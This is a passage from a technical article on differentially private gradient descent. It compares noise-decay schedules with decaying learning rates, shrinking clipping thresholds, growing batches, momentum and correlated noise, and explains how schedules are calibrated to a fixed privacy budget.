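The gain from decay almost disappears when the error shrinks slowly. With r = 0.99 and 50 steps, decay lowers the noise error by only about 2%, from 0.159 to 0.156, because noise from the first step still has 37% of the influence of noise from the last. Starting error also makes up most of the total, since 0.366 of it remains after 50 steps. The gain is still small when each schedule runs for its own best number of steps, with a total error of 0.509 for constant noise and 0.500 for decaying noise.

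Larger datasets favour decay. The noise on the average gradient is proportional to 1/N, so ten times as many records make K a hundred times smaller. Less noise makes longer runs worthwhile, but under constant noise every extra step takes privacy budget from the steps that matter most. The table shows this for r = 0.9, with each schedule at its best length.

| Records | K | Constant noise: steps | Constant noise: error | Decaying noise: steps | Decaying noise: error | Ratio of errors |
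|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10⁻⁴ | 28 | 1.74 × 10⁻² | 44 | 0.99 × 10⁻² | 1.8 |
| 10N | 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ | 87 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 |
| 100N | 10⁻⁸ | 72 | 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 131 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 |

Each tenfold increase in the data adds about 1.15 to the ratio, so the advantage of decay grows with the logarithm of N. The example uses a constant learning rate, and a falling one would by itself reduce the effect of late noise.

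### Many parameters, many rates of forgetting

A real model has many parameters, and its loss is steeper in some directions than in others. Noise fades quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, calculated the effect for linear regression with a single pass through the data and no clipping. Their formula is exact in the limit where the number of parameters and the number of records grow together. Leaving out regularisation, noise added at time s raises the final loss directly in proportion to

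η(s)²·Σ_i h_i·exp(−2·h_i·H(s)),

where h_i is the curvature in direction i and H(s) is the total learning rate still to come after time s. The learning rate enters twice. A large η at time s magnifies the noise added then, and large learning rates afterwards help to erase it.

Flat directions reduce the benefit of decay. Suppose a loss has two directions, a steep one in which each step multiplies earlier noise by r = 0.9, and one with a tenth of the curvature, where r = 0.99. Over 50 steps, decay would cut the noise error by 62% if only the steep direction were present, but the best schedule for both cuts it by 26%. That schedule's privacy charge per step rises by only a third over the first 25 steps and then quadruples over the last 25, so the noise stays nearly level at first and drops towards the end. An exponential schedule cannot match this shape.

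Noise also has an indirect effect in Lin and colleagues' equations. It raises the current error, which makes the gradients of individual examples more variable and so disturbs later steps. Early noise therefore fades more slowly than the direct formula implies, which again narrows the gap between the influence of early and late noise.

### A theorem beyond quadratic losses

Hong and colleagues extended the contraction argument to losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, at every θ,

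‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ·(f(θ) − f*),

where f* is the lowest possible loss. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Some non-convex losses meet the condition, but it rules out saddle points and poor local minima, so it can hold for a neural network at most in part of the parameter space.

Their proof starts from the one-step inequality above with η = 1/M. The guaranteed progress is then ‖g‖²/(2M), and the condition makes this at least μ/M times the remaining excess loss. The noise adds DG²σ_t²/(2MN²), where D is the number of parameters and G is a bound on the norm of each example's gradient, in the role of C. On average, then,

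f(θ_{t+1}) − f* ≤ γ·(f(θ_t) − f*) + DG²σ_t²/(2MN²), with γ = 1 − 1/κ and κ = M/μ.

Applying this T times and dividing by the starting excess loss gives the bound

γ^T + α·Σ γ^(T−t)·2ρσ_t².

The constant α is the relative error that one step would add if it used the whole privacy budget, so it corresponds to K in the quadratic example. It is proportional to D/(ρN²). The influences in the bound again grow exponentially towards the end of training, here by a factor of 1/γ per step. The square-root law therefore multiplies the best noise variance by √γ at each step, which is the theoretical argument for exponential decay.

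Hong and colleagues then choose the number of steps that minimises the bound. For a large dataset and fixed κ, the minimum is of order κ²α with the best decaying noise and κ²α·ln(1/(κα)) with constant noise. Decaying the noise therefore removes a factor that grows like ln N, because α shrinks as 1/N². The same factor makes the ratio in the table grow in the quadratic example.

The theorem compares upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower error. A 2017 bound for constant noise by Di Wang, Minwei Ye and Jinhui Xu contained the factor ln² N because they treated every step as equally influential. Hong and colleagues reduced this to ln N, still for constant noise, by tracking each step's influence, without changing the algorithm. Decaying the noise removes the remaining factor of ln N from the bound, and for quadratic losses the exact formulas confirm that this second saving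 is real.

Minimising the bound can also give the wrong rate of decay. If a one-parameter quadratic has a curvature of M/10 and η = 1/M, then r = 0.9, and the best schedule lowers the noise variance by 10% per step. The bound has γ = 0.9, so the schedule that minimises it lowers the variance by only 5% per step. This does not raise the error very much. With K = 10⁻⁴ and 44 steps, the slower decay gives an error of 0.0121, against 0.0099 for the best schedule and 0.0233 for constant noise.

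The role of curvature is less clear than Hong and colleagues suggest. The ratio κ compares the steepest curvature with the constant μ, which is the flattest curvature if the loss is a strongly convex quadratic. They conclude that decay helps most when κ is very large, because the minimal bound is then of order 1 for decaying noise and of order 1/α for constant noise. But this large gap comes from running the constant schedule for too long. Both bounds are relative to the starting excess loss, so a run that takes no steps has a value of 1. With κ = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the theorem's choice of about 100 steps gives constant noise a bound of roughly 100, far worse than not training at all.

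Decay helps less when κ is very large, as with r = 0.99, because the influences are then almost equal over any run of practical length, and constant noise is optimal when influences are equal. To be useful, decay needs a run that lasts several times κ steps and a privacy budget large enough to make such a run worthwhile. Hong and colleagues also show that momentum, which averages recent gradients, evens out the influences and reduces the benefit of decay.

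### Random batches flatten the best schedule

All these schedules assume that a step costs 1/(2σ_t²). Under Poisson sampling with secret batches, Du and colleagues' central-limit formula makes the total depend on the sum of e^(1/σ_t²) − 1 instead. Minimising Σ a_t σ_t² with that sum fixed gives the condition

a_t σ_t⁴ = λ·exp(1/σ_t²),

where λ is a constant that the budget determines. Without sampling, the condition is a_t σ_t⁴ = λ. The extra factor exp(1/σ_t²) is close to 1 when σ_t is large, but at σ_t = 0.5 it is about 55. It penalises low noise, so σ_t falls less as the influence rises.

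Differentiating the condition shows that, with sampling, the noise multiplier σ_t falls at 1/(1 + 1/(2σ_t²)) times the rate without sampling. With r = 0.9, the unsampled schedule lowers σ by 5.1% per step throughout. The sampled schedule lowers it by 4.6% per step when σ = 2, by 3.5% when σ = 1 and by 1.7% when σ = 0.5.

A 44-step schedule that starts at σ = 3 would end at σ = 0.31 without sampling, but at 0.60 with it. For the schedule that fell from 24 to 2.5, the two rules give nearly the same values, so the exponential form is close to optimal for runs that stay at high noise. If σ approaches 1 or less, the best schedule flattens towards the end. The central-limit formula may understate the privacy loss from low-noise steps, so a more accurate accountant could flatten the schedule further.

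### A general law with no preference for early or late steps

The square-root law holds for any list of influences, whether or not they increase over time. Biccari and Song state it for models with many parameters, learning rates that vary and updates that change from step to step. They approximate training by linear updates around the noise-free run. If J_t is the matrix by which the steps after t multiply a small disturbance, the influence of step t is proportional to

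η_t²·(C/B)²·Tr(J_tᵀ W J_t),

where B is the batch size and W is a matrix that describes how the final loss weights errors in different directions. The best charge is again proportional to √a_t. They conclude that the optimal schedule has "no intrinsic early- or late-time preference". Noise should be low at the steps whose disturbances have the largest effect on the final model, wherever in the run these occur. In one of their test problems the computed schedule was almost flat.

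The best noise level can rise during part of training if errors grow before they shrink. Near a saddle point the loss curves downwards in some directions, and gradient descent magnifies errors along them. Suppose an error grows by 5% per step during the first 25 steps and shrinks by 5% per step during the next 25. Noise from the first step ends at 89% of its original size, because the growth and shrinkage nearly cancel. Noise from step 25 ends at only 28%, and noise from the last step stays at full size. The best noise multiplier therefore almost doubles between steps 1 and 25, then falls back over the second half. A steadily decaying schedule would add the most noise at some of the most influential steps.

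For nonlinear training, Biccari and Song replace the matrix J_t with an adjoint, the derivative of the final loss with respect to the model at an earlier step, which can be computed by applying the chain rule backwards through the whole training run. Their optimality condition involves the average product of this derivative and the noise at step t. Integration by parts over the Gaussian noise turns that average into the average curvature of the final loss as a function of the model just after step t. Noise at a step does harm to the extent that the final loss curves upwards in response to a change in the model at that step.

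Biccari and Song measure the expected squared distance between the final model and the one the same run would have reached without noise. Only the last step's noise is guaranteed to increase this distance. It is independent of everything before it, so it adds its full variance whatever the loss function. Reducing it always reduces the distance, so every optimal schedule uses the whole privacy budget. Biccari and Song prove no such result for earlier steps, and in a nonlinear run more noise early on could in principle bring the final model closer to the noise-free one. As they acknowledge, the distance is only a stand-in for accuracy, since a model can be far from the noise-free one and predict equally well.

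The theoretical case for spending more of the privacy budget late depends on judging a run by its final model, as practitioners usually do. Du and colleagues instead analysed the average squared gradient norm over all steps, a common measure for non-convex losses. Noise at every step then counts equally, and with a fixed clipping threshold the best noise is constant. If the threshold C_t falls during training, the best noise under their bound has a standard deviation proportional to √C_t, so the noise multiplier should rise as the threshold falls. Their algorithm instead lowers the threshold and the multiplier together. They note that curvature varies during training, which would change the best schedule, and recommend choosing the schedule by its performance in experiments.

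### Where the contraction argument can fail

Clipping weakens the argument's main premise, that early noise fades exponentially. In the quadratic example, the gradient grows in proportion to the disturbance, so each step removes the same fraction of it. With clipping, a step can move the model back by at most ηC, however far the noise has pushed it. Once every gradient exceeds C, early noise fades at a constant speed, which can be much slower than exponential decay, so it affects the final model more than the formulas predict.

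For a model with a million parameters, σ = 8 and batches of 600, the noise on the average gradient has a norm of about 13C, while the norm of the average clipped gradient cannot exceed about C. *Inference and Interference* reports evidence that clipping hinders recovery from noise, using a noise multiplier of 2.4 and a clipping threshold of 1 (ε = 1). With noise but no clipping, the network reached the same final test accuracy as ordinary training. Clipping slowed progress after the first few epochs, and combining clipping with noise gave the worst results. A schedule that starts with very high noise relies on recovering from that noise later.

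The argument also depends on which models the privacy guarantee covers. Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, study linear regression with one pass through the data, one record per step, and a guarantee only for the final model. They add noise directly to the parameters, and the record used at step k has the protection of all the noise from step k onwards. The privacy parameter of the run is the largest value over k of

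η_k / √(s_k² + … + s_T²),

where s_j is the standard deviation of the noise at step j in units of 2C.

With a constant learning rate, the best schedule under this guarantee is the opposite of decay, with all the noise added at the last step. Only that noise hides the last record, so it has to be large enough on its own. It is then large enough for every earlier record too, and noise at earlier steps would add error without improving the guarantee. If the learning rate falls, the last record needs less noise, and the best schedule spreads the rest over earlier steps, with s_k² proportional to η_k² − η_{k+1}².

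Late noise still does the most harm per unit in this setting, but it also protects the most records. The result relies on the convex loss of linear regression and a cap on the learning rate, which together prevent a step from moving two nearly identical runs further apart. Ordinary neural network training guarantees neither condition.

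## Can a falling learning rate, a lower clipping threshold or a larger batch do the same job?

In the one-parameter quadratic example, a falling learning rate can fully replace decaying noise. The learning rate multiplies both the gradient and the noise, so lowering it late in training shrinks the noise without changing the privacy guarantee. A lower clipping threshold or a larger batch also reduces late noise. Momentum, averaging and correlated noise change how much of the noise remains in the final model.

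### Learning-rate decay

Let the learning rate η_t vary from step to step in the quadratic example, where h is the curvature. Noise added at step t reaches the final model with weight

w_t = η_t · (1 − η_{t+1}h) · … · (1 − η_T h),

and √a_t, the square root of the step's influence, is proportional to w_t. Let P be the product of (1 − η_s h) over all steps, which is the fraction of the starting distance that remains at the end. Each h·w_t equals the product over the steps after t minus the product over the steps from t onwards. These differences telescope, so

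w_1 + … + w_T = (1 − P)/h.

All learning-rate schedules that reduce the starting point's influence by the same factor therefore have the same total weight, provided that no η_s h exceeds 1. The smallest possible noise error, (Σ √a_t)²/(2ρ), depends only on this total. With the numbers above (K = 10⁻⁴ and ηh = 0.1), it is 0.01·(1 − P)². With the best noise schedule for each, all learning-rate schedules with the same P do equally well.

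Constant noise is best when all the weights are equal, which happens when 1/η_{t+1} = 1/η_t + h. One such schedule is η_t = 1/(h(t + 1)). It starts at five times the constant rate of 0.1/h, drops below that rate after the ninth step and is about a fifth of it at step 44, the last step. The table compares the final errors at the same privacy budget.

| Learning rate | Noise multiplier | Final error |
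|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0.0233 |
| Constant | Best decaying schedule | 0.0099 |
| 1/(h(t + 1)) | Constant | 0.0101 |
| 1/(h(t + 1)) | The same decaying schedule | 0.045 |

With 100 steps, lowering the learning rate while keeping the noise constant also gives an error of 0.0099. Decaying both makes the error more than four times as large as decaying either alone. The falling learning rate has already made the steps equally influential, so the noise schedule uses most of the privacy budget on a few steps that matter no more than the others. A noise schedule that helps at a constant learning rate can therefore increase the error when the learning rate also falls.

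This learning rate is close to the standard choice for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least λ in every direction. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, note that the typical learning rate for such losses is η_t = 1/(λt).

If the batches are secret, a falling learning rate with constant noise does better than decaying noise. The earlier schedule, which lowers σ from 1.5 to 0.86, uses as much of the privacy budget as constant σ = 1. Even if each run uses the learning rate that suits its noise, the decaying run ends with 11% more noise variance, because privacy loss rises steeply at low noise.

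### Where the equivalence breaks down

No learning rate schedule can equalise the weights of the noise from different steps in two directions of different curvature, because 1/η_t would have to grow by a different amount per step for each direction. If a second direction has a tenth of the curvature and the learning rate follows 1/(h(t + 1)) to suit the steep one, 71% of the starting distance remains in the flat direction after 44 steps, compared with 64% at the constant rate. Noise from the first step also moves the final model 17 times as far in the flat direction as noise from the last. A learning rate that suits the flat direction would be ten times as large, and its first step would overshoot the minimum in the steep direction and land four times as far from it on the other side.

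Curvature also changes as a neural network trains. If it is h_t at step t, the telescoping sum fixes the total of h_t·w_t but not the total of w_t. Learning-rate schedules then differ in how much noise they leave, and those that make most of their progress while the curvature is high leave less.

Batch sampling adds a third difference, which favours learning-rate decay. A gradient computed on a random batch varies even without privacy noise. Lowering the noise multiplier doesn't reduce that variation, whereas lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of both the variation and the privacy noise. If the sampling variance is the same at every step, the constant learning rate in the example leaves 2.4 times as much sampling variance in the final model after 44 steps as the falling one.

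Clipping works against a falling learning rate, because a small late rate further slows the recovery of a clipped run from earlier noise.

### Tests of decaying learning rates under constant noise

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with constant noise and a learning rate of 1/√(2 + ct). They tried four noise levels, from 1.6 to 12.8, and six values of c from 0 to 0.5, where c = 0 keeps the learning rate at about 0.71. Every falling learning rate gave a lower test error than the constant one at every noise level. However, they tried only one constant rate, which may be too high for such noisy gradients. A smaller constant rate might have closed some of the gap.

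In *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training*, Kalinin and Andersson made a fairer comparison by tuning the learning rate separately for each amount of decay. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs at ε = 9 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with σ = 0.479 throughout. Exponential decay gave higher validation accuracy than a constant learning rate. The best constant rate was 0.4, while the best eightfold decay started at 0.8 and ended at 0.1. As in the quadratic example, the better schedule took larger steps early and smaller ones late.

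Decaying the noise multiplier instead would use a lot of privacy budget in that run. By the central-limit formula, a step with σ = 0.4 uses 6.7 times as much of the budget as one with σ = 0.479.

Linear and cosine decay also helped DP-SGD, both on CIFAR-10 and when Kalinin and Andersson trained the language model BERT on IMDB film reviews at ε = 4. Their polynomial schedule reduced accuracy. This schedule lowers the learning rate almost to its final value within the first few steps, so the rate is nearly constant for the rest of training.

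### Should noise rise as the learning rate falls?

Wu and colleagues also concluded that the noise multiplier should rise as the learning rate falls. Their utility bound contains the product of two sums, Σ η_t²σ_t² and Σ 1/σ_t². The first measures the noise that enters the model, and the second measures the privacy loss. The product is smallest when σ_t² is proportional to 1/η_t, so if the learning rate falls to a quarter, the noise multiplier doubles. The noise in the update, which is proportional to η_tσ_t, still halves. If the learning rate is constant, the product is smallest when the noise is constant too.

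With a learning rate of 1/√(20 + t) over 23,520 steps, this rule raises σ almost sixfold and cuts the noise term in the bound by a factor of about 1.9. The bound concerns the smallest expected gradient at any step of the run, so it counts early noise in full, as if later training never reduced its effect. For the final model of the quadratic example, the best noise schedule depends on how quickly the learning rate falls, and constant noise is best when the learning rate is 1/(h(t + 1)).

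Their experiments show that the comparison can depend on when accuracy is measured. They pre-trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-100 images, then trained it on CIFAR-10 with that learning rate, using rising or constant noise. They ran each combination of five privacy levels, four clipping thresholds and three run lengths five times. In one of the strictest-privacy settings (C = 2.5, 60 epochs), when each run was scored at its best point in training, rising noise reached 48.6% validation accuracy against 38.1% for constant noise. At the end of training, constant noise was slightly ahead, at 37.2% against 35.9%. Picking the best point also requires public validation data or extra privacy budget.

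The large gaps appeared mostly in settings that suited neither method. When each method used its own best clipping threshold and run length, the final model trained with rising noise led by at most 0.2 percentage points at any of the five privacy levels, which is within the spread between repeated runs. With a well-chosen threshold and a falling learning rate, the noise schedule hardly affected accuracy in these tests.

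### Lowering the clipping threshold

Lowering the clipping threshold C_t during training reduces the noise without raising the privacy cost. Du and colleagues call this sensitivity decay. In their rule,

C_t = C_0 · v^(t/T),

where v is the fraction of the starting threshold that remains at the end. They tried values of v from 0.1 to 0.8. The noise multiplier is the one that ordinary DP-SGD would use for the same budget. With v = 0.1, the noise at the end is a tenth of its starting size.

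The effect of lowering the clipping threshold C_t depends on how many gradients exceed it. If all of them do, clipping scales every gradient to length C_t, so halving C_t halves both the signal and the noise. Only the product η_t C_t matters in that case, and decaying the threshold is equivalent to decaying the learning rate. If no gradient exceeds even the lowered threshold, the change reduces the noise and leaves the signal unchanged.

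The second case can bring a larger gain than either learning-rate decay or noise decay. Suppose every record's gradient in the quadratic example shrinks by 10% per step, as fast as the total gradient, and the threshold shrinks with them. The influences are then equal, constant σ is optimal, and the error after 44 steps is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0099 for the best decaying noise. This calculation ignores the clipping of gradients that noise has pushed above the threshold.

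In practice, the gradients of individual records usually aren't zero at the minimum, and clipping them moves the point where training settles. Reducing the noise or training for more steps doesn't remove this bias. Take four records with values 0, 0, 0 and 4, and a model with one parameter θ that minimises the squared distance to them. Each gradient is θ minus the record's value. Without clipping, training settles at the mean, 1, where three gradients of +1 cancel one of −3. With C = 1, the last gradient is clipped to −1 and training settles at 1/3. With C = 0.1, it settles at 1/30, close to the median of 0.

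Lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule also relies on gradients shrinking on a similar schedule. Du and colleagues saw gradient norms rise for part of an ordinary DP-SGD run, and a falling threshold would clip such gradients more and more heavily. The threshold's level also strongly affects accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Wu and colleagues, 60 epochs with constant noise at the strictest privacy level gave a final accuracy of 55.6% with C = 0.5 and 11.1% with C = 5. A gain from lowering the threshold may therefore mean only that the starting value was too high.

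### Larger batches late in training

A larger batch reduces the noise on the average gradient, but it also raises the sampling rate q, which increases the privacy loss. When σ is large, each step uses about q²/σ² of the privacy budget, so doubling the batch uses about as much of the budget as halving σ and reduces the noise on the average gradient by the same amount.

At low noise, doubling the batch uses much less of the privacy budget than halving σ. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 0.5 multiplies the budget each step uses by 31, while doubling the batch at σ = 1 multiplies it by 4. The larger batch also halves the variance from batch sampling. However, it doubles the computation, and the trainer has to be able to control the batch size. Hong and colleagues point out that a server in federated learning often can't, because each client updates the model locally.

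Feldman and colleagues' Snowball-SGD increases the batch size during training. It passes through the data once and guarantees privacy only for the final model, under replace-one neighbours. The loss must be convex and reasonably smooth, with gradient norms of at most L. The learning rate is constant, and the noise on the average gradient has a constant standard deviation of s per coordinate.

Replacing a record in the batch at step t changes the average gradient by at most 2L/B_t, where B_t is the batch size. All the noise from step t onwards helps to hide that change, so the record's privacy parameter is

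μ = 2L / (B_t · s · √(T − t + 1)),

which corresponds to a zCDP cost of μ²/2. Records in the last few steps have little noise after them. Snowball-SGD gives every record the same protection by making B_t proportional to 1/√(T − t + 1).

For a model with 10,000 parameters, 10,000 steps, μ = 1 and s = L/100 as in their theorem, the batch has 2 records at the first step, 3 at the halfway point, 20 when 100 steps remain and 200 at the last step. The run needs at most 50,000 records. The noise multiplier, which is the noise on the summed gradients divided by L, rises from 0.02 to 2. This is the opposite of a decaying schedule because, as in the linear-regression result of Bombari and colleagues, only the last noise protects the last record. An observer who saw the intermediate models would learn far more about the early records than μ = 1 allows.

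### Phased training and the optimal rates

The second method that Feldman and colleagues propose trains in phases and adds noise only between them. With n records, phase i runs ordinary gradient descent on n/2^i of them, one record per step, with learning rate η_i = η/4^i. At the end of the phase, the algorithm averages the models from that phase and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 4Lη_i/μ. The next phase starts from the result.

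The privacy argument relies on stability. If the loss is smooth enough for the learning rate, replacing one record changes the phase's average model by at most 2Lη_i, and the noise is 2/μ times that bound. Each record appears in only one phase, so the privacy losses don't add up across phases.

With 1,024 records there are ten phases, which use 512, 256 and so on down to a single record. The noise falls by a factor of four from each phase to the next, but its ratio to the sensitivity stays the same. The noise can fall only because the falling learning rate makes later phases less sensitive to each record. Each phase also starts close enough to the minimum to correct most of the noise from the phase before.

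Both methods reach the optimal rate for convex losses. On new data, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

DL · (1/√n + √d/(μn)),

where D is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and d is the number of parameters. The first term is the error that remains without privacy, and the second is the price of privacy. If d is no larger than n and μ = 1, the price is at most as large as the error that was already there. Both methods compute n gradients, as many as the best non-private algorithm needs, while an earlier private method with the same rate needed on the order of n^1.5 when d is at most n.

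Snowball-SGD with a constant learning rate is slower than this rate by a factor of about ln n. It reaches the rate if the learning rate stays constant for the first half of the run, halves for the next quarter, halves again for the next eighth and so on. In Hong and colleagues' theory, decaying noise removes a similar logarithmic factor from the bound for a different class of losses. For strongly convex losses, Feldman and colleagues prove a faster rate, proportional to 1/n + d/(μ²n²), by repeating the method in phases.

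### Momentum and averaging

Momentum updates the model with a running average of gradients, which at each step keeps a fraction β of its old value and adds a fraction 1 − β of the new gradient. With the common value β = 0.9, the last gradient of a run gets only 10% of the weight it would have if training continued, because no later steps apply the rest. The gradient from ten steps earlier gets 69%. A decaying schedule uses the most privacy budget per step at the end of the run, so with momentum it reduces the noise most in gradients that the model barely uses.

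In the bound that Hong and colleagues prove, momentum makes the influence of the steps fall over time in runs up to a certain length, so the best noise rises. The early gradients get extra weight because the algorithm scales up the running average while it contains few terms. The length limit is roughly the point at which training without noise would have cut the remaining loss to a fraction 1 − β of its starting value. With β = 0.9, the influence falls at most tenfold over such a run, and the best noise multiplier rises by at most 78%. In longer runs the influence grows towards the end, as it does without momentum.

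The prediction of rising noise depends on narrow assumptions. For β = 0.9, the theorem requires a learning rate of at most about 0.0017/M, where M is the smoothness constant. This is 600 times smaller than the rate in the theorem without momentum. Both theorems compare only upper bounds.

Averaging the models from several steps evens out the influence of each step's noise more directly. In the quadratic example, constant noise and a constant learning rate gave an error of 0.0233 after 44 steps. Averaging the last 22 models lowers this to 0.0135, which recovers about three quarters of the gain from the best decaying noise. Averaging all the models of a 500-step run gives 0.0100, because with so many steps the poor early models carry little weight and noise from almost every step has the same influence.

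Averaging the models from different steps uses no privacy budget if the accountant adds up the privacy loss of all steps, but a guarantee that covers only the final model does not protect the average. Feldman and colleagues construct a process in which the first k updates keep the model and add noise, and every later update resets the model to zero before adding fresh noise. The last model reveals nothing about the early data, but the average can leak far more because it includes the early models.

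### Noise that cancels across steps

All the methods so far add independent noise at each step. Matrix-factorization methods instead reuse old noise with the opposite sign, so that later steps subtract part of what earlier steps added. In one standard version, if z_t is the fresh Gaussian noise drawn at step t, the algorithm adds

z_t − z_{t−1}/2 − z_{t−2}/8 − z_{t−3}/16 − …

to the gradient. The name comes from the privacy analysis. Write the sequence of models as a matrix A applied to the sequence of gradients, and factor A into a product BC. The algorithm adds independent noise to C times the gradients and then multiplies by B, which is post-processing.

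The cancellation raises the sensitivity, because each gradient now affects several of the noisy values, with weights of 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on in the version above. For 2,048 steps in which each record appears once, the sensitivity rises by a factor of 1.87, and z_t has to be larger by the same factor. The noise left in the running sum of gradients then has a standard deviation 3.5 times what a single step would need for the same guarantee. With independent noise, the factor would be √2,048, or about 45. This comparison leaves out subsampling amplification, which favours independent noise, and assumes a constant learning rate and no contraction.

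Kalinin and Andersson adapt the cancellation to a falling learning rate. When the rate falls exponentially, their method multiplies the weight on each old noise term by the factor by which the rate has fallen since that term was drawn. They measure error as the largest standard deviation of the noise in any model during the run. For a single pass through the data, the adapted method's error is of order ln(n/ln(1/β)), which is the best possible, where n is the number of steps and β is now the final learning rate as a fraction of the starting one. The method designed for a constant rate has an error of order √(ln n · ln(n/ln(1/β))).

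These expressions differ little in practice, by about 5% with 2,048 steps and an eightfold decay if the hidden constants are equal. The fitted method is clearly better only when the learning rate falls very steeply. When Kalinin and Andersson computed the average error over all steps instead of the largest error, the fitted method was worse over much of the range they examined.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 9, a falling learning rate substantially improved every correlated-noise method. Fitting the noise cancellation to the schedule further improved Kalinin and Andersson's own method, most of all with linear decay. It didn't reliably help two other methods, which choose the cancellation by numerical optimisation. For an eightfold decay, fitting these two to the schedule raised the noise multiplier they needed by about 10%. Kalinin and Andersson suggest that training doesn't fully make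 up for the extra noise at each step, because large noise makes training behave nonlinearly. A lower calculated error therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate model.

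## How is a decay schedule chosen without spending extra privacy?

The simplest way is to fix a formula for the noise multiplier before training, then solve for its one free parameter so that the total privacy loss equals the budget. The calculation needs only the budget, the number of steps and the sampling rate, so it reveals nothing about the records. Adjusting the noise while the model trains, or trying several schedules to see which works best, needs more care because both use information from the private data.

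### Decay formulas and their calibration

Yu and colleagues defined their four fixed schedules with the formulas below. Here t is the epoch number (starting from 0), σ_0 is the starting noise multiplier, and the noise stays constant within an epoch.

- Time-based decay: σ_t = σ_0/(1 + kt).
- Exponential decay: σ_t = σ_0·e^(−kt).
- Step decay: σ_t = σ_0·k^⌊t/P⌋, which multiplies the noise by k once every P epochs.
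- Polynomial decay: σ_t = (σ_0 − σ_end)·(1 − t/P)^k + σ_end, which reaches σ_end after P epochs.

The constant k has a different meaning in each formula. In the MNIST runs, every schedule started at σ_0 = 10 and stopped when another epoch would have exceeded the budget of ρ = 0.78125, with privacy loss counted once per epoch. The last column of the table gives the constant noise multiplier that uses the whole budget over the same number of epochs.

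| Schedule | Settings | Epochs | Last multiplier | ρ used | Constant multiplier, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | k = 0.05 | 38 | 3.51 | 0.761 | 4.93 |
| Exponential | k = 0.01 | 71 | 4.97 | 0.776 | 6.74 |
| Step | k = 0.6, P = 10 | 31 | 2.16 | 0.682 | 4.45 |
| Polynomial | k = 3, σ_end = 2, P = 100 | 44 | 3.48 | 0.770 | 5.31 |

For the exponential schedule, epoch t has a charge of e^(0.02t)/200, which starts at 0.005 and grows by 2% per epoch. The sum over n epochs is

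(e^(0.02n) − 1) / (200·(e^0.02 − 1)),

which equals 0.776 for 71 epochs and 0.797 for 72. Constant noise over 71 epochs has σ = √(71/1.5625) ≈ 6.74. The decaying run is noisier than this for its first 40 epochs and less noisy for the remaining 31.

Fixing σ_0 first and letting the budget decide the length can waste part of the budget. The step schedule leaves 13% unused, because a further epoch at σ = 2.16 would cost 0.107 and only 0.099 remains. It is better to choose the length and the shape first and then solve for the starting noise. If σ_t = σ_0·s_t, where s_t is the shape, the budget requires

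σ_0 = √( Σ (1/s_t²) / (2ρ) ).

For the 31-epoch step schedule this gives σ_0 = 9.34, so every epoch has 6.6% less noise than in the run that started at 10. For the exponential schedule it gives 9.97, a negligible change. Calculating in this order also makes it easy to match the length of a constant-noise run. Yu and colleagues instead did this by keeping σ_0 = 10 and searching over k in steps of 0.0001.

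### Calibration with random batches

When the accountant gives credit for secret random batches, the starting noise no longer has a simple formula. Du and colleagues solve this for exponential decay with what they call the growing-μ method, because they describe each step by μ_t = 1/σ_t, which grows as the noise falls. In terms of the noise multiplier, their rule is

σ_t = σ_0·f^(t/T),

where T is the number of steps and f is the fraction of the starting noise that remains at the end. They first convert the target ε and δ into a total μ, using the exact relation between μ, ε and δ for Gaussian noise. They then look for the σ_0 at which the central-limit formula, q²·Σ(e^(1/σ_t²) − 1), gives μ². The sum falls steadily as σ_0 rises, so a binary search finds the answer.

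The earlier example has q = 0.005, 10,000 steps and the privacy budget of a run with constant σ = 1. If the noise halves over the run (f = 0.5), starting at σ_0 = 1 gives a sum 6.9 times what the budget allows, and starting at 2 gives less than half of what it allows. The midpoint, 1.5, gives a sum 6% over the budget. Repeatedly halving the interval gives σ_0 ≈ 1.53, so the noise falls from 1.53 to 0.76. Without credit for sampling, the same shape and constant-noise baseline would give 1.47 falling to 0.74. The search also works with a numerical accountant instead of the central-limit formula, which avoids the risk of understating ε.

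### Lowering the noise when accuracy stalls

A formula fixed in advance cannot respond to training progress. Yu and colleagues' fifth schedule multiplies σ by a factor k below 1 whenever validation accuracy has improved by no more than a set threshold since the last comparison. Accuracy fluctuates under noisy training, so they average it over the last m checks and compare these averages every few epochs.

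The MNIST experiment started at σ = 10, with k = 0.7, m = 5, a threshold of one percentage point and a comparison every ten epochs. σ stayed at 10 for 29 epochs, at 7 for the next 20 and at 4.9 for the next ten. The last five epochs, at σ = 3.43, used 27% of the privacy budget, which ran out after 64 epochs.

Checking accuracy on public validation examples uses none of the privacy budget. In this experiment, however, Yu and colleagues took 5,000 validation images out of the training set. In a real application, such validation records would be as private as the rest of the training data, and exact accuracy figures would leak information about them.

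Adding noise to the accuracy figures would solve the problem with little downside. One validation record changes the number of correct predictions by at most 1. If the trainer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6.4 to this count, each check has a charge of 1/(2·6.4²) ≈ 0.0122, and 64 checks have a total charge of 0.78125. The validation records never enter a training batch, so each record is exposed through either the checks or training, but not both. The overall guarantee is therefore the larger of the two totals, which is still 0.78125. On 5,000 validation images, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.13 percentage points of accuracy. The main drawback is having 5,000 fewer training records.

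### A private search for a useful step

Lee and Kifer's algorithm uses the training data to decide when the gradient is too noisy. It uses all the records at every iteration.

1. Clip and sum the gradients, add Gaussian noise with charge ρ_g, and scale the result to length one.
2. Compute the total loss after moving in the opposite direction by each of 20 candidate step sizes. One candidate is always zero.
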